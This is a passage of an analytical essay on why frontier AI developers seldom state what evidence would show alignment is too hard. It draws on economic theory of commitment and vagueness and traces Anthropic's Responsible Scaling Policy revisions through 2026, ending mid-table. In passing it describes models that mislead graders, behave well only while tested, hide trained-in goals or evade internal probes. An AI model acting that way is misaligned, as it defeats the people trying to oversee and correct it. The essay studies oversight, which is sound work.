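# Why AI developers seldom say what evidence would show that alignment is too hard

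## What a condition for giving up on alignment would contain

AI alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, even when it is more capable than they are. The companies that build the most capable models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all do research on alignment, and some have said publicly that it might fail. They have rarely said which findings would persuade them that it was failing, or what they would do next. This may be because nobody yet knows what such findings would look like, or, less innocently, because naming them would cost the companies money.

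Alignment might be too hard because of the way developers train models. They reward answers they like and discourage answers they don't, which works as long as somebody can tell the good answers from the bad. Anthropic's strategy essay *Core views on AI safety* (2023) uses chess to show how that could fail. A grandmaster easily spots a novice's bad moves, but a novice has little hope of spotting a grandmaster's. People might reward a misleading answer because it persuaded them, and so teach the model to mislead. A model that understood it was being tested might also behave well only until the test was over. Even good test results are therefore hard to interpret. Anthropic expected that if its research on supervising models went well, it would produce models that looked aligned on very hard tests. It conceded that this could mean either that alignment was easy or that the situation was about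 as bad as it could be.

### The five parts

A pessimism condition states what evidence would lead an institution to conclude that alignment is too hard to achieve on its present course. Many statements loosely fit this definition, including "We will stop if it becomes too dangerous," which commits the speaker to almost nothing.

A crisp condition has five parts. The first is an observable, something people can measure or witness. The second is a threshold, the value at which the observable counts as bad news. The third is a judge, and it matters a lot whether that is the chief executive or somebody the chief executive cannot dismiss. The fourth is a date or a schedule of reviews, since a condition that nobody has to check by a particular day may never be checked. The fifth is a consequence, such as stopping training, warning a government or changing the direction of research. A condition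 with all five parts can still be foolish, for example if the observable measures the wrong thing. The parts only make it possible for an outsider to tell whether the condition has come true and whether the institution has kept its word.

Capability thresholds resemble a pessimism condition, but they trigger precautions based on what a model can do. They appear in safety frameworks, the policies in which companies explain how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from their models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that tests frontier models, gives many examples. One of Anthropic's was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that crosses such a threshold requires tighter security and stronger safeguards against misuse. The threshold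 doesn't show whether a model is aligned, since a perfectly obedient model could cross it and a treacherous one could lack the ability. The code of practice under the EU's AI Act also requires companies to define risk tiers by what a model can do, while considering what it tends to do (its propensities) is optional. In many frameworks, companies also promise to halt if they cannot make the safeguards good enough. Where the missing safeguard is alignment itself, that promise comes close to a pessimism condition.

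### A worked example

Anthropic's 2023 essay contains one of the earliest passages in which a leading developer discussed giving up on alignment. It describes optimistic scenarios, where existing techniques are largely sufficient; intermediate ones, where catastrophe is possible but enough work can prevent it; and pessimistic ones, where safety is "an essentially unsolvable problem" and nobody should build very advanced AI. In the pessimistic case, the company said its role would be to gather the evidence and sound the alarm. The table compares that passage with the five parts. The right-hand column is invented to show what a precise version might look like, and no company has adopted it.

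| Part | Anthropic's passage | Invented crisp version |
|---|---|---|
| Observable | Partly present: the failure of safety techniques would be a "key indicator" | One team trains hidden goals into 20 copies of the newest model and applies the company's best alignment training; a second team, not knowing the goals, looks for whatever remains |
| Threshold | Absent | Hidden goals survive undetected in more than 5 of the 20 copies, in two rounds running |
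| Judge | Absent | Five outside researchers on fixed terms, whom the company cannot dismiss |
| Date | Absent | A round every January and July, with results public within 30 days |
| Consequence | Present for the world (prevent the development of dangerous AI), unclear for Anthropic's own models | The company trains nothing more capable than the model it tested until a later round comes in below the threshold, and tells governments why |

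The passage scores low, but it puts the burden of proof on safety, which the marks do not reflect. Anthropic warned that signs of a pessimistic scenario "may be sudden and hard to spot", and concluded that it should keep assuming it might be in one until it had sufficient evidence otherwise. A company that worked this way would not need a warning sign to make it stop, because it would need evidence of safety before each step forward. But Anthropic did not say how much evidence would be sufficient or who would judge, and it is hard to name anything it did in the following years that the assumption plainly ruled out. In the same essay, Anthropic did announce a plan for commitments that outsiders could check, and it published its Responsible Scaling Policy six months later.

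The invented version also has problems. A goal that researchers plant may be easier to find than one that develops unnoticed in training, and a capable model might realise it is being tested. The threshold of five copies in twenty is arbitrary. A false alarm would stop a safe developer while its rivals carried on, and a false all-clear could be worse. Anthropic was already planning to train dangerous traits into small models to study them, so such a test is plausible, but a sceptic could fairly say that a precise number only makes a poor test look rigorous.

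### Two requests

*Labs should be explicit about why they are building AGI* had asked for conditions of this general kind by late October 2023. The post, on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers argue in public, started from the observation that three large developers called misaligned AI a potentially existential threat and were trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) anyway. It granted that they might have reasons, such as wanting to get there before a less careful lab or China, fearing a world with several competing centres of AI power, or needing large models to learn how to align still larger ones. It asked labs to say which reasons applied, and supplied a draft statement in which a lab would name "specific, verifiable observations about the world" that would make it "strongly consider" stopping.

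Even this request falls short of a precise condition. It calls for something observable but not for a judge or a date, and "strongly consider" is a soft consequence. It also differs slightly from a condition for giving up on alignment, because a lab whose only reason for continuing was competition would have to stop once its competitors did, however its alignment research was going.

Replies to the same post on LessWrong discussed how such disclosures might hurt a company. One commenter wanted something simpler, a page giving the leadership's estimate of the chance that AI kills more than a billion people, and wondered whether customers would think the company mad. Another guessed that if OpenAI put the figure at 10% while Meta dismissed the subject as fearmongering, OpenAI would lose a lot of business and become a target for regulators. A third doubted this because Anthropic's chief executive,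 Dario Amodei, had publicly given odds of about 25% and the company did not seem to have suffered. A later reviewer judged that no lab had done what the post asked, and singled out Anthropic's essay as falling short. This reviewer did not think a responsible developer should pause alone, so someone can want companies to state their conditions without wanting any of them to stop by itself.

Sixteen companies made governments a firmer-sounding promise by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Britain and South Korea announced at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Four more companies signed later. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, which commits each signatory to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless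 adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Signatories must explain how they chose the thresholds and give examples, and it should be possible to assess whether a threshold has been breached. In the extreme, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

The consequence here is blunt, but almost everything else is left to the companies. Each chooses its own observables and thresholds and judges for itself whether the remaining risk is low enough to proceed, with governments and other outsiders contributing "as appropriate". Signatories were due to publish a framework by the summit in France in early 2025, but the agreement set no timetable for checking the thresholds afterwards. Because the science was still developing, they could change their approach if they publicly explained why. On the day, Beth Barnes of METR welcomed an agreement to set "red lines", while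 OpenAI's Anna Makanju particularly welcomed the emphasis on refining approaches as the science develops, and the text supports both descriptions.

By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published frameworks. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not, including Mistral and Zhipu. These six include all three Chinese signatories, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out. The other two were IBM, which had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, whose framework covers AI on devices. Of the twelve frameworks, METR found capability thresholds in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. Only those of Google DeepMind, Naver and xAI listed misalignment or loss of control as a separate threat, though others covered related dangers such as a model that automates AI research. Anthropic has since included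 misaligned systems in high-stakes settings among the subjects of its thresholds, according to the July 2026 version of its *Transparency Hub*.

A company can publish a safety framework without binding itself to much. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve documents against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and phrases like "may consider" were common around serious steps such as pausing. They also found revisions that had weakened earlier commitments without a clear justification. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally near certain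 red lines. The institute campaigns on AI risk and several of its reviewers share its concerns, as Axios noted in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), so its grades should be discounted somewhat, but Stelling and colleagues had also found weakened commitments using a different method.

### Three explanations of vagueness

The most charitable explanation is that the science cannot yet support a threshold, so an honest developer declines to invent one. There is decent evidence for this. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to derive common thresholds for all companies. They gave up on setting a number for biological weapons because the available evidence was too thin to defend one, and biological misuse is a far better-defined problem than alignment. FAR.AI's *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) describes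 a July 2026 meeting of nearly 200 people, where speakers reported that models can learn to evade some probes of their internals and that on some benchmarks models had already surpassed the experts who grade them.

Another explanation is that developers keep their wording vague on purpose, because a clear threshold could frighten customers, give a regulator or a plaintiff something to quote, or force a stop that rivals would exploit. Economists have modelled when this kind of vagueness is beneficial. Anterola and colleagues also see pressure between companies, because once one adopts triggers that are weaker or harder to verify, the others have a reason to match it.

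The last possible reason is internal disagreement, though there is little direct evidence for it. If some of a company's leaders think alignment is nearly solved and others think it is close to hopeless, they may settle on a vague statement that both groups can accept. In its 2023 essay, Anthropic declined to take a strong stance on which scenario was most likely, which could reflect such disagreement but could equally reflect uncertainty. The only internal disagreement the essay mentions is about how fast capabilities will grow.

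These causes can operate together, but which of the five parts are missing can help tell them apart. Ignorance about alignment may explain a missing observable or threshold, but it is a poor explanation for a missing judge or review date, since naming those requires no science of alignment. Stelling and colleagues calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. For analysing and evaluating risk, that imaginary company got only 39%, against a median of 17%, so no company does it well. For governance, meaning who decides and who checks, it got 75%, against a median of 20%, so better practices exist but most companies have not adopted them. This is evidence against ignorance being the only cause. It does not prove that incentives are responsible, since young organisations also neglect governance for more ordinary reasons, and the scores describe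 documents, which may differ from conduct.

Changes in wording over time are another clue. If ignorance is the cause, the wording should become more precise as measurement improves, whereas if incentive is the cause, it should loosen as models approach the threshold. A company may also loosen a threshold because it has learned that the old one was in the wrong place, but then we would expect it to set a better one and give reasons. Real cases can be hard to classify. Anthropic once wrote that its threshold for cyberattacks was "not clear at present", and Anterola and colleagues report that in February 2026 it dropped that category from its voluntary policy without settling where the threshold should be. However, Anthropic says that its separate framework for legal compliance does sort models into tiers for cyber risk.

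Comparing different speakers also helps identify the cause of the vagueness. Nonprofits and government institutes have no models to sell, so if their conditions are as vague as the companies', ignorance looks like a more likely cause. If the cause is disagreement, individual employees should hold precise conditions that contradict one another. If the cause is incentive, a company should be more precise in private than in public, or more precise about a halt that would also bind all its rivals than about one that would bind only itself.

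## When it pays a company to be specific

When a company states a condition for giving up on alignment, it is partly promising to do something later that would hurt its business, and by then it may have good reasons not to do it. Economists have studied such promises since the 1970s, mostly with governments and central banks in mind, and have also studied when a speaker gains by being vague. None of this work is about AI, but it gives a fairly clear idea of when a self-interested company would write a precise condition.

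### Promises that outsiders see through

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gave the classic account. In one of its examples, a government would prefer that nobody built houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not pay for dams and levees. People would build elsewhere if they believed this, but they can see that once the houses exist, protecting them will be the government's best option. So they build on the plain, and the government pays for the dams and levees. Only a law against building there would have stopped them.

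The government picks the best action available at every point, given what people have already done, so it is neither short-sighted nor dishonest. But people decided what to do by predicting that action. When the government considers levees, it takes the houses as given. If it could bind itself in advance, it would also consider how its levee policy affects whether people build. The two approaches would lead to the same choice only if people ignored future policy, or if their response to it made no difference. The surprise, as Stokey (2003) points out in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, was that this happens even in a society of identical households, with no greedy despot and no conflict of goals.

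An AI company's promise to stop has the same weakness. The promise might attract cautious researchers, persuade regulators to hold off and encourage rivals to make the same promise. By the time the condition for stopping is met, the company already has those benefits. It also has data centres to pay for and competitors close behind, so carrying on may look like the best choice. Anyone who foresees this will put little trust in the promise from the start.

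Kydland and Prescott proposed replacing judgement with rules that were simple enough for everyone to notice a breach, and slow to change except in emergencies. They suggested, for example, a two-year delay before new monetary or fiscal rules took effect. This comes close to a clear condition with fixed reviews. But the exception for emergencies would work badly for an AI company, because almost everyone there would see a failed alignment test as an emergency.

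### A worked model

The numbers in this example are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. A company promises to stop if a certain test goes badly, which has a probability of p = 0.2. Stopping while rivals continue would cost it L = $100 billion in lost business. Breaking the promise would cost it R = $10 billion, through departing staff, angry regulators and embarrassment. If the test goes badly, the company breaks its promise because that is cheaper than stopping. The expected cost of making the promise is therefore p × min(L, R), or 0.2 × $10 billion = $2 billion. Outsiders can make the same calculation, so they discount the promise.

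| Situation | L | R | If the condition fires | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals continue, weak penalty | $100bn | $10bn | Company breaks the promise | $2bn |
| Rivals continue, strong penalty | $100bn | $150bn | Company stops | $20bn |
| Rivals stop too | $5bn | $10bn | Company stops | $1bn |
| Rivals continue, vague wording | $100bn | $1bn | Company breaks the promise | $0.2bn |

Raising R to $150 billion, perhaps through legal penalties, makes the promise believable because stopping is now cheaper than breaking it. But the promise's expected cost rises tenfold to $20 billion, and the company will make it only if being believed is worth more than that. A penalty that makes promises credible therefore also makes them rarer. In the third row, rivals stop as well, so the company loses little ground by stopping and L falls to $5 billion. A collective promise can therefore be cheap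 and still believable, even with the original weak penalty.

Vague wording lowers R. If people can't agree whether the condition has been met, the company can carry on and lose perhaps $1 billion of goodwill. Careful readers give it no credit for such a promise, but some readers are less careful, and because the promise costs only $0.2 billion, it doesn't need to impress many of them to pay for itself.

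The model leaves out conscience. Some leaders may sincerely fear misaligned AI and intend to stop whatever the consequences. A bigger penalty for failing to stop wouldn't deter them, because they never expect to incur it, so they could prove their sincerity by accepting one. *Vagueness, Credibility, and Government Policy* (Haubrich, 1995) gives a similar example, in which a firm builds an expensive headquarters to show that it means to stay. An insincere company would expect to incur the penalty and would refuse it. By this reasoning, if a company says it would stop but avoids every penalty for failing to do so, that is some evidence of insincerity. However, a sincere company might also refuse if it thought the test could be wrong.

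The company might also refuse because it has no idea what p is. *Ambiguity aversion and incompleteness of contractual form* (1998) starts from decision makers whose knowledge is so imprecise that a range of probabilities describes their beliefs better than a single one. If the company knows only that p lies between 0.02 and 0.6, the promise in the second row costs between $2 billion and $60 billion. A cautious board would plan for a cost near the top of that range and decline. Ignorance can therefore give a company an incentive to be vague, so the two explanations are not entirely separate.

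### False alarms and the case for flexibility

So far, the condition has fired only when it should. Now suppose that some alarms are false. A justified stop is worth $300 billion to the public, and a needless one costs it $100 billion, for example by delaying medicines or letting a less careful developer gain ground. The condition still fires with probability 0.2. If half the alarms are false and the company always obeys the rule, the public gains $20 billion on average (0.1 × 300 − 0.1 × 100). If nine in ten are false, the public loses $12 billion on average (0.02 × 300 − 0.18 × 100) and would be better off if the company had never made the promise.

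A company that keeps its options open looks again when the alarm goes off. We assume, generously, that it recognises every false alarm, and that it stops in a fraction s of the cases where the danger is real. If half the alarms are false, its approach is worth s × $30 billion, which beats the rigid rule when s is above two-thirds. If nine in ten are false, flexibility is better even if the company ignores every alarm. In general, flexibility beats the rigid rule when s > 1 − fC/tB, where t and f are the chances of a true and a false alarm, B is the benefit of a justified stop and C is the cost of a needless one.

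High stakes can reverse this result. If a justified stop averts a catastrophe worth $10 trillion, the flexible company has to stop on at least 91% of true alarms to do as well as the rigid rule, even when nine alarms in ten are false. The company in the first row of the table stops on none of them. But if rivals would cause the same catastrophe anyway, stopping alone averts very little, so B is much smaller and the rigid rule loses most of its value. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic has argued against rigid commitments on related grounds. People may disagree about flexibility simply because they disagree about B and s, and a company is not a neutral judge of its own s.

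Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, studied how to get some of each. They modelled a person who is tempted to spend too much now but who will also learn something relevant before deciding, such as how much they need the money this year. Committing the person to a fixed plan in advance removes the temptation but wastes the new information. The dilemma arises only because the information is private. If an outsider could observe and verify it, the person could sign a contract that depended on it and keep both commitment and flexibility.

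An outside judge with access to the test results could let an AI company continue after a false alarm, so the company wouldn't make that decision itself. A developer who worried only about false alarms should want such a judge. How well this works depends on whether outsiders could check the evidence, and with alignment they may often have to weigh one research team's hunch against another's.

Amador and colleagues found that when the information stays private, the best arrangement always includes a minimum level of saving, with more or less freedom above it. Anyone who wants to save less than the minimum wants to spend more than their earlier self would have approved of, whatever they have learned since, so letting them do it has no value. In the main case, the best arrangement consists only of this minimum, which rises as temptation grows. They also apply the mathematics to a government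 that values public spending more than its citizens do, where the minimum becomes a cap on spending. Ambrus and Egorov (2013), in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, later corrected two of the results, showing that the best arrangement can also involve "money-burning", a penalty that destroys value without benefiting anyone.

An AI company is in roughly that government's position. It learns privately how alignment is going, and it has its own reasons to continue. A similar arrangement would let the company interpret ambiguous results but set a fixed limit at the bad end of the range, and the limit would get stricter as the money at stake grew. This is a better argument against total vagueness than against flexibility, since the company would still make most ordinary decisions.

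### Being vague in order to be believed

People can also learn something about what the company believes from a pessimism condition. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that carry no penalty and that nobody can check. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed sender and a receiver who acts on the sender's report. In equilibrium, the sender reveals only a range in which the truth lies, and the reports are more informative when the two want similar things. *Cheap Talk and the Fed* (Stein, 1989) applies this to the US Federal Reserve, which can announce ranges for its goals but cannot announce them both precisely and credibly, because it would like to manipulate expectations.

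Haubrich works through an example with a bank regulator. The regulator's preferred level of risk, m, lies anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the regulator knows it. The bank wants to take slightly more risk, m + b. If the regulator announces m exactly, the bank adds b. The regulator therefore understates m, the bank expects this and adds more, and the bank can't trust any exact figure. It can still trust a broad statement. When b is 1/24, the regulator can choose among three, where "low" means anything up to 1/2, "medium" means 1/2 to 5/6, and "high" means anything above that. The regulator would tell a small lie if it could, but with only three statements any lie is a big one and would push the bank too far from what the regulator wants. The same equations allow only two statements once b reaches 1/12, and at 1/4 the bank can learn nothing from any announcement.

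If an AI company takes the regulator's place, m is how dangerous the company thinks its models are. Governments and the public would probably respond with more caution than the company would like, so it is tempted to understate the danger. In the example, the widest band is at the low end and the narrowest is at the high end, so reassurance should be vague, while alarming statements, which go against the speaker's interest, can be more exact. Dario Amodei's odds of about 25% would fit this pattern, though one remark by one executive is a weak test.

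Haubrich called the theory "intriguing, but not entirely compelling". The three statements hold up only if a small departure from the expected wording would greatly change the bank's beliefs. With many banks that want different things, the reactions average out and the arrangement can collapse. This is a problem for an AI company, which addresses investors, employees, regulators and rivals in the same document. *When and how much to talk*, a working paper on monetary policy, reached a harsher conclusion than Stein's: imprecise announcements mean something only if it is possible to constrain the central bank, and doing so can greatly reduce its flexibility. Haubrich thought outside pressure could produce precise statements, but only if it brought the two sides' interests closer or created a way to commit.

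Central bankers still disagree about how specific to be. Wake Forest University's *New economic research suggests less can be more in Federal Reserve announcements* (2026) describes a study of Treasury markets from 1994 to 2025, which found that markets reacted more strongly when the Fed's guidance was more precise. In 2011, for example, the Fed promised low rates "at least through mid-2013", but at other times it has said only that policy would be "data dependent". *The Fed's forecasts keep missing, so it may stop making them* (Hoffman, 2026) reports that the Fed's chair, Kevin Warsh, argued for saying less at the 2026 Jackson Hole conference. A company that published an alignment threshold could expect a similar reaction from investors. If six failures in twenty would make the company stop, even five would matter to its shareholders.

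Evidence from the Fed also supports the more innocent explanation. In *Reputation for Confidence*, Gati and Handlan (2025) modelled a central bank that is deliberately imprecise, partly because it is unsure of its own forecasts, and that makes more precise announcements as its confidence rises. They found internal Fed documents and newspaper text largely consistent with this. An institution can therefore have strategic reasons to be vague and still become clearer when it knows more.

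### Gaps that serve a purpose

Contracts often leave important things unsaid, usually because writing everything down is too expensive or because nobody can think of everything. Bernheim and Whinston's *Incomplete Contracts and Strategic Ambiguity* (1998) argues for another reason, which is that once some aspects of performance are impossible to verify, it is often best to leave others unspecified, even if the parties could have verified them. The economist Rasmusen (2001) explains that a party who would otherwise be easy to exploit can use an omitted term as a threat. Specifying only what is measurable can also concentrate effort there at the expense of everything else.

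The second danger is familiar in AI. A company bound by the invented test for hidden goals would have good reason to train models until they passed it, and less reason to look for problems the test misses. A looser condition would let a regulator respond to whatever turned up. But this defence works only if a regulator, or somebody else, is able to respond. When a company publishes a vague policy on its own website, the company decides what the policy requires, and nobody outside can threaten to penalise it.

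Rasmusen gives another reason for silence. By proposing an extra clause, someone may reveal that they know something bad. If a start-up asked its investors to accept a clause allowing it to halt all training, the investors might wonder why it expected to need that clause.

Vagueness can also help an organisation hold together. The communication scholar Eisenberg (1984) argued that clarity is a poor standard for judging how well organisations communicate, because ambiguity lets people with different aims unite behind the same words, makes change easier and protects those who are already privileged. *Strategic ambiguity as a rhetorical resource for enabling multiple interests* (Jarzabkowski, Sillince and Shaw, 2010) describes how this happened over three years at a British business school that had adopted the goal of "internationalisation". Different groups interpreted the goal to suit themselves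 and shifted between their own interests and the school's. They never agreed on one meaning but could still act together, at least temporarily.

A sentence such as "We will stop if alignment proves intractable" could serve the same purpose inside a divided AI company. People will probably be comfortable with it until they have to act on it, and the trouble will probably start when somebody proposes a numerical threshold. *Ambiguity in Organization Theory* (Cappellaro, Compagni and Vaara, 2023) distinguishes uncertainty, a lack of information that more facts can partly cure, from ambiguity, a confusion of meanings that facts alone do not settle. Better alignment tests would help with uncertainty but not necessarily with ambiguity.

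### Why silence may not give a company away

An older argument suggests that this vagueness should not last. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* credits Grossman and Milgrom, who each published in 1981, with starting a line of work in which speakers can withhold information but cannot lie. Suppose four companies, again invented, privately know that their chances of an alignment failure are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, and can prove it. If none of them publishes, investors assume the average, 25%, for each. The safest company therefore gains by publishing its 10%. The average for the silent companies is now 30%, so the company at 20% publishes too. That raises the average to 35%, so the company at 30% does the same. Investors can then infer that the last company is at 40%, so they learn all four figures without a law requiring disclosure.

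The chain of disclosures breaks easily. Nobody can yet prove an estimate of how likely alignment is to fail. A written condition is easier to disclose, because anyone can read it, but the company cannot prove that it would honour the condition. Disclosure may also harm a company, perhaps because a plaintiff could quote what it published. If that harm equals 12 extra points of perceived risk, the safest company still publishes, because doing so lowers its perceived risk by 15 points, but the next safest would gain only 10 points and stays silent.

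The argument also works only if the audience agrees on which answer is bad. An investor might avoid a company for naming its stopping point, while a cautious researcher might avoid one for not doing so. The LessWrong commenters who discussed disclosure in 2023 disagreed about whether a frank estimate would hurt a company at all.

Perhaps most importantly, the audience has to be sure that the silent company has something to disclose. In alignment, the company may have nothing. If half of all silent companies have no useful estimate, silence is much weaker evidence about any one of them, and a company with bad news is hard to tell apart from those with no news. A company that knows more than it says therefore benefits if the public believes that nobody knows enough, even if that belief is mostly true.

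### Predictions

In the worked model, each prediction about incentives has a fairly specific cause. As a threshold approaches, p rises. At p = 0.8, the believable promise in the second row has an expected cost of $80 billion rather than $20 billion, so a company should want looser wording. Enforceable documents raise R. A promise that depends on rivals lowers L, and an organisation with no models to sell already has a small L.

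| Where to look | If incentives are the cause | If ignorance is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Wording as models near a threshold | It loosens | It becomes more exact as evidence grows |
| Documents that a court or regulator can enforce | Conditions found elsewhere are missing | They are as vague as any other document |
| Promises to stop | They come to depend on what rivals do | They are equally vague with or without rivals |
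| Bodies with less to lose | They are more specific than companies | They are as vague as companies |

Some of these tests are better than others. A company might make its promise depend on rivals because it honestly believes that stopping alone would do no good, so making the promise conditional is weak evidence of self-interest. Nonprofits and government institutes have fewer sales to lose, but they may need donors or access to the companies' models, and they often see less of the evidence. If they write precise conditions anyway, that is strong evidence against ignorance as the explanation for developers' vagueness, but their failure to do so would support that explanation only slightly.

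How companies react to each other should also be informative. If silence is embarrassing, one company's precise condition should push others to publish theirs. Anterola and colleagues describe an opposing pressure, towards weaker triggers.

The best comparison is between two documents that one company issues at about the same time, on the same question, but with different penalties for being wrong. The company knows the same amount when it writes both, so a lack of knowledge cannot explain why one is more specific than the other.

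## Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 to 2026

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. It revised the promise several times, then dropped it in February 2026 and published its reasons. These predictions can therefore be tested against a long written record.

The promise was part of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic's safety framework, which sorted models and safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was for the models the company already had. ASL-3 was for more dangerous models, such as any that could significantly help someone make a biological weapon. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

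A safeguard against misuse might be a filter that blocks dangerous answers, or better protection for the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Safeguards against a model that might turn on its developers would have to include evidence that the model was aligned, or that it was too weak to do much harm. This requirement brought the promise close to a pessimism condition, but the danger arose mainly at ASL-4 and above, levels that Anthropic never properly defined. When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) explained that it had intentionally left them "largely undefined" until it knew more about what such capable models would be like.

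Ignorance explains this gap well enough in 2023, when language models were little more than chat programs. But Anthropic had also promised to define the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below. It withdrew that promise in version 2.1, on 31 March 2025, and activated ASL-3 in May. Its reason, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), was that capability thresholds don't naturally fall into discrete levels. Anthropic promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The same revision made other parts of the policy more detailed, adding a threshold for helping state weapons programmes and splitting the threshold for AI research in two.

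### A wider escape clause

METR developed the idea of RSPs in 2023 together with Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. METR's introductory post addressed the problem that cautious developers might slow down while careless ones pressed on. It proposed an escape clause, which Karnofsky (2026) quotes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. A company could keep going if it thought the risk from other developers was unacceptably high and it had "exhausted other avenues" for preventing that risk, including campaigning intensively for regulation. It would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using the clause and that its own work was no longer safe.

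Anthropic's own clause of 2023 was narrow. The company could imagine loosening its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards an imminent global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. Version 2.0, of October 2024, was broader. Anthropic might lower its requirements if another developer put the world at serious risk by passing a capability threshold, or being about to pass one, without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the danger. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. METR had wanted companies to press for regulation before lowering their requirements.

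Competitors with weaker safeguards are fairly normal in an industry, unlike rogue states on the brink of causing a catastrophe. The wider clause therefore removed the worked model's worst case for a company, in which it stops while its rivals continue. More than a year before Anthropic dropped the pause, its promise already depended on what rivals did.

### Tests and thieves

The original policy specified evaluations in advance, required them every three months, and called for a sixfold safety buffer between the models Anthropic tested and the dangerous threshold. Version 2.0 replaced much of this with a requirement that Anthropic make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold, and lengthened the interval between evaluations to six months. Anthropic explained that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance, that the three-month schedule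 had favoured frequent evaluations over good ones, and that nobody could yet say with confidence how large the buffer should be.

Anthropic (2026), on its page of RSP updates, also admitted some small breaches. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late, some of those evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and the tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer. One lesson it drew was that it needed more flexibility. This looks more like learning than evasion, especially since an affirmative case requires the company to show that its model is safe. But outsiders lost a standard that anyone could understand, failing a named test, and now have to judge whether a company has argued well enough that its model is safe.

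The revision of 14 May 2025 looks worse, because Anthropic narrowed the list of thieves its ASL-3 security had to stop in the same month that it activated ASL-3. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and it now excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic argues in the changelog that the weapons risk at this level came from large numbers of users, who were more likely to get around a model's safeguards than to steal its weights. Karnofsky adds that stopping sophisticated employees with authorised access would have been unrealistic in the time available. Both reasons may be true, but the incentive explanation predicts that a company will loosen a standard just as it has to meet it.

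### The February 2026 rewrite

The part of the old policy closest to a test of alignment was a threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model would cross if it could fully automate entry-level AI research. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to identify the most pressing risks from misaligned goals and explain how it had dealt with them. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold, but said that confidently ruling out that it had was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway.

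Two weeks later, on 24 February, version 3.0 removed the promise to pause. Anthropic's announcement gave three reasons. Its test results were no longer clear enough to persuade anyone else to act. Politics had moved away from safety and towards competitiveness and growth. And the safeguards for the higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. For example, the research organisation RAND had described its top standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. A company that cared only about appearances would probably have done that, since it would have attracted less attention.

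Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In the policy itself, Anthropic warned that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace. It added, however, that this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

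Anthropic replaced the promise to pause with several measures, including a table of capability thresholds. The table lists the safeguards Anthropic thinks the whole industry should adopt alongside those it plans to adopt regardless of what others do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

Another part is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that are explicitly not hard commitments. Some are precise. In February 2026 Anthropic set itself the goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal method that could find ways past its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its public bug bounty combined. It stated "moderate confidence" that it would succeed. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it finished in October. So the company can set a measurable goal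 with a deadline when it thinks it can reach the goal and missing it would have no drastic consequences.

Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and the riskiest of those it uses internally. Each report must assess the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision. If they rely heavily on the argument that rivals would cause much of the danger anyway, they also need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps choose the board. An outside review is required only if the report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and Anthropic has removed significant information from the public version. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to request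 one.

### When Anthropic still promises to delay

Appendix A of the policy contains what remains of the promise. Its three conditions stayed the same from version 3.0 to version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026. "Highly capable" here means past the threshold for automated AI research.

| Scenario | What has to be true | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
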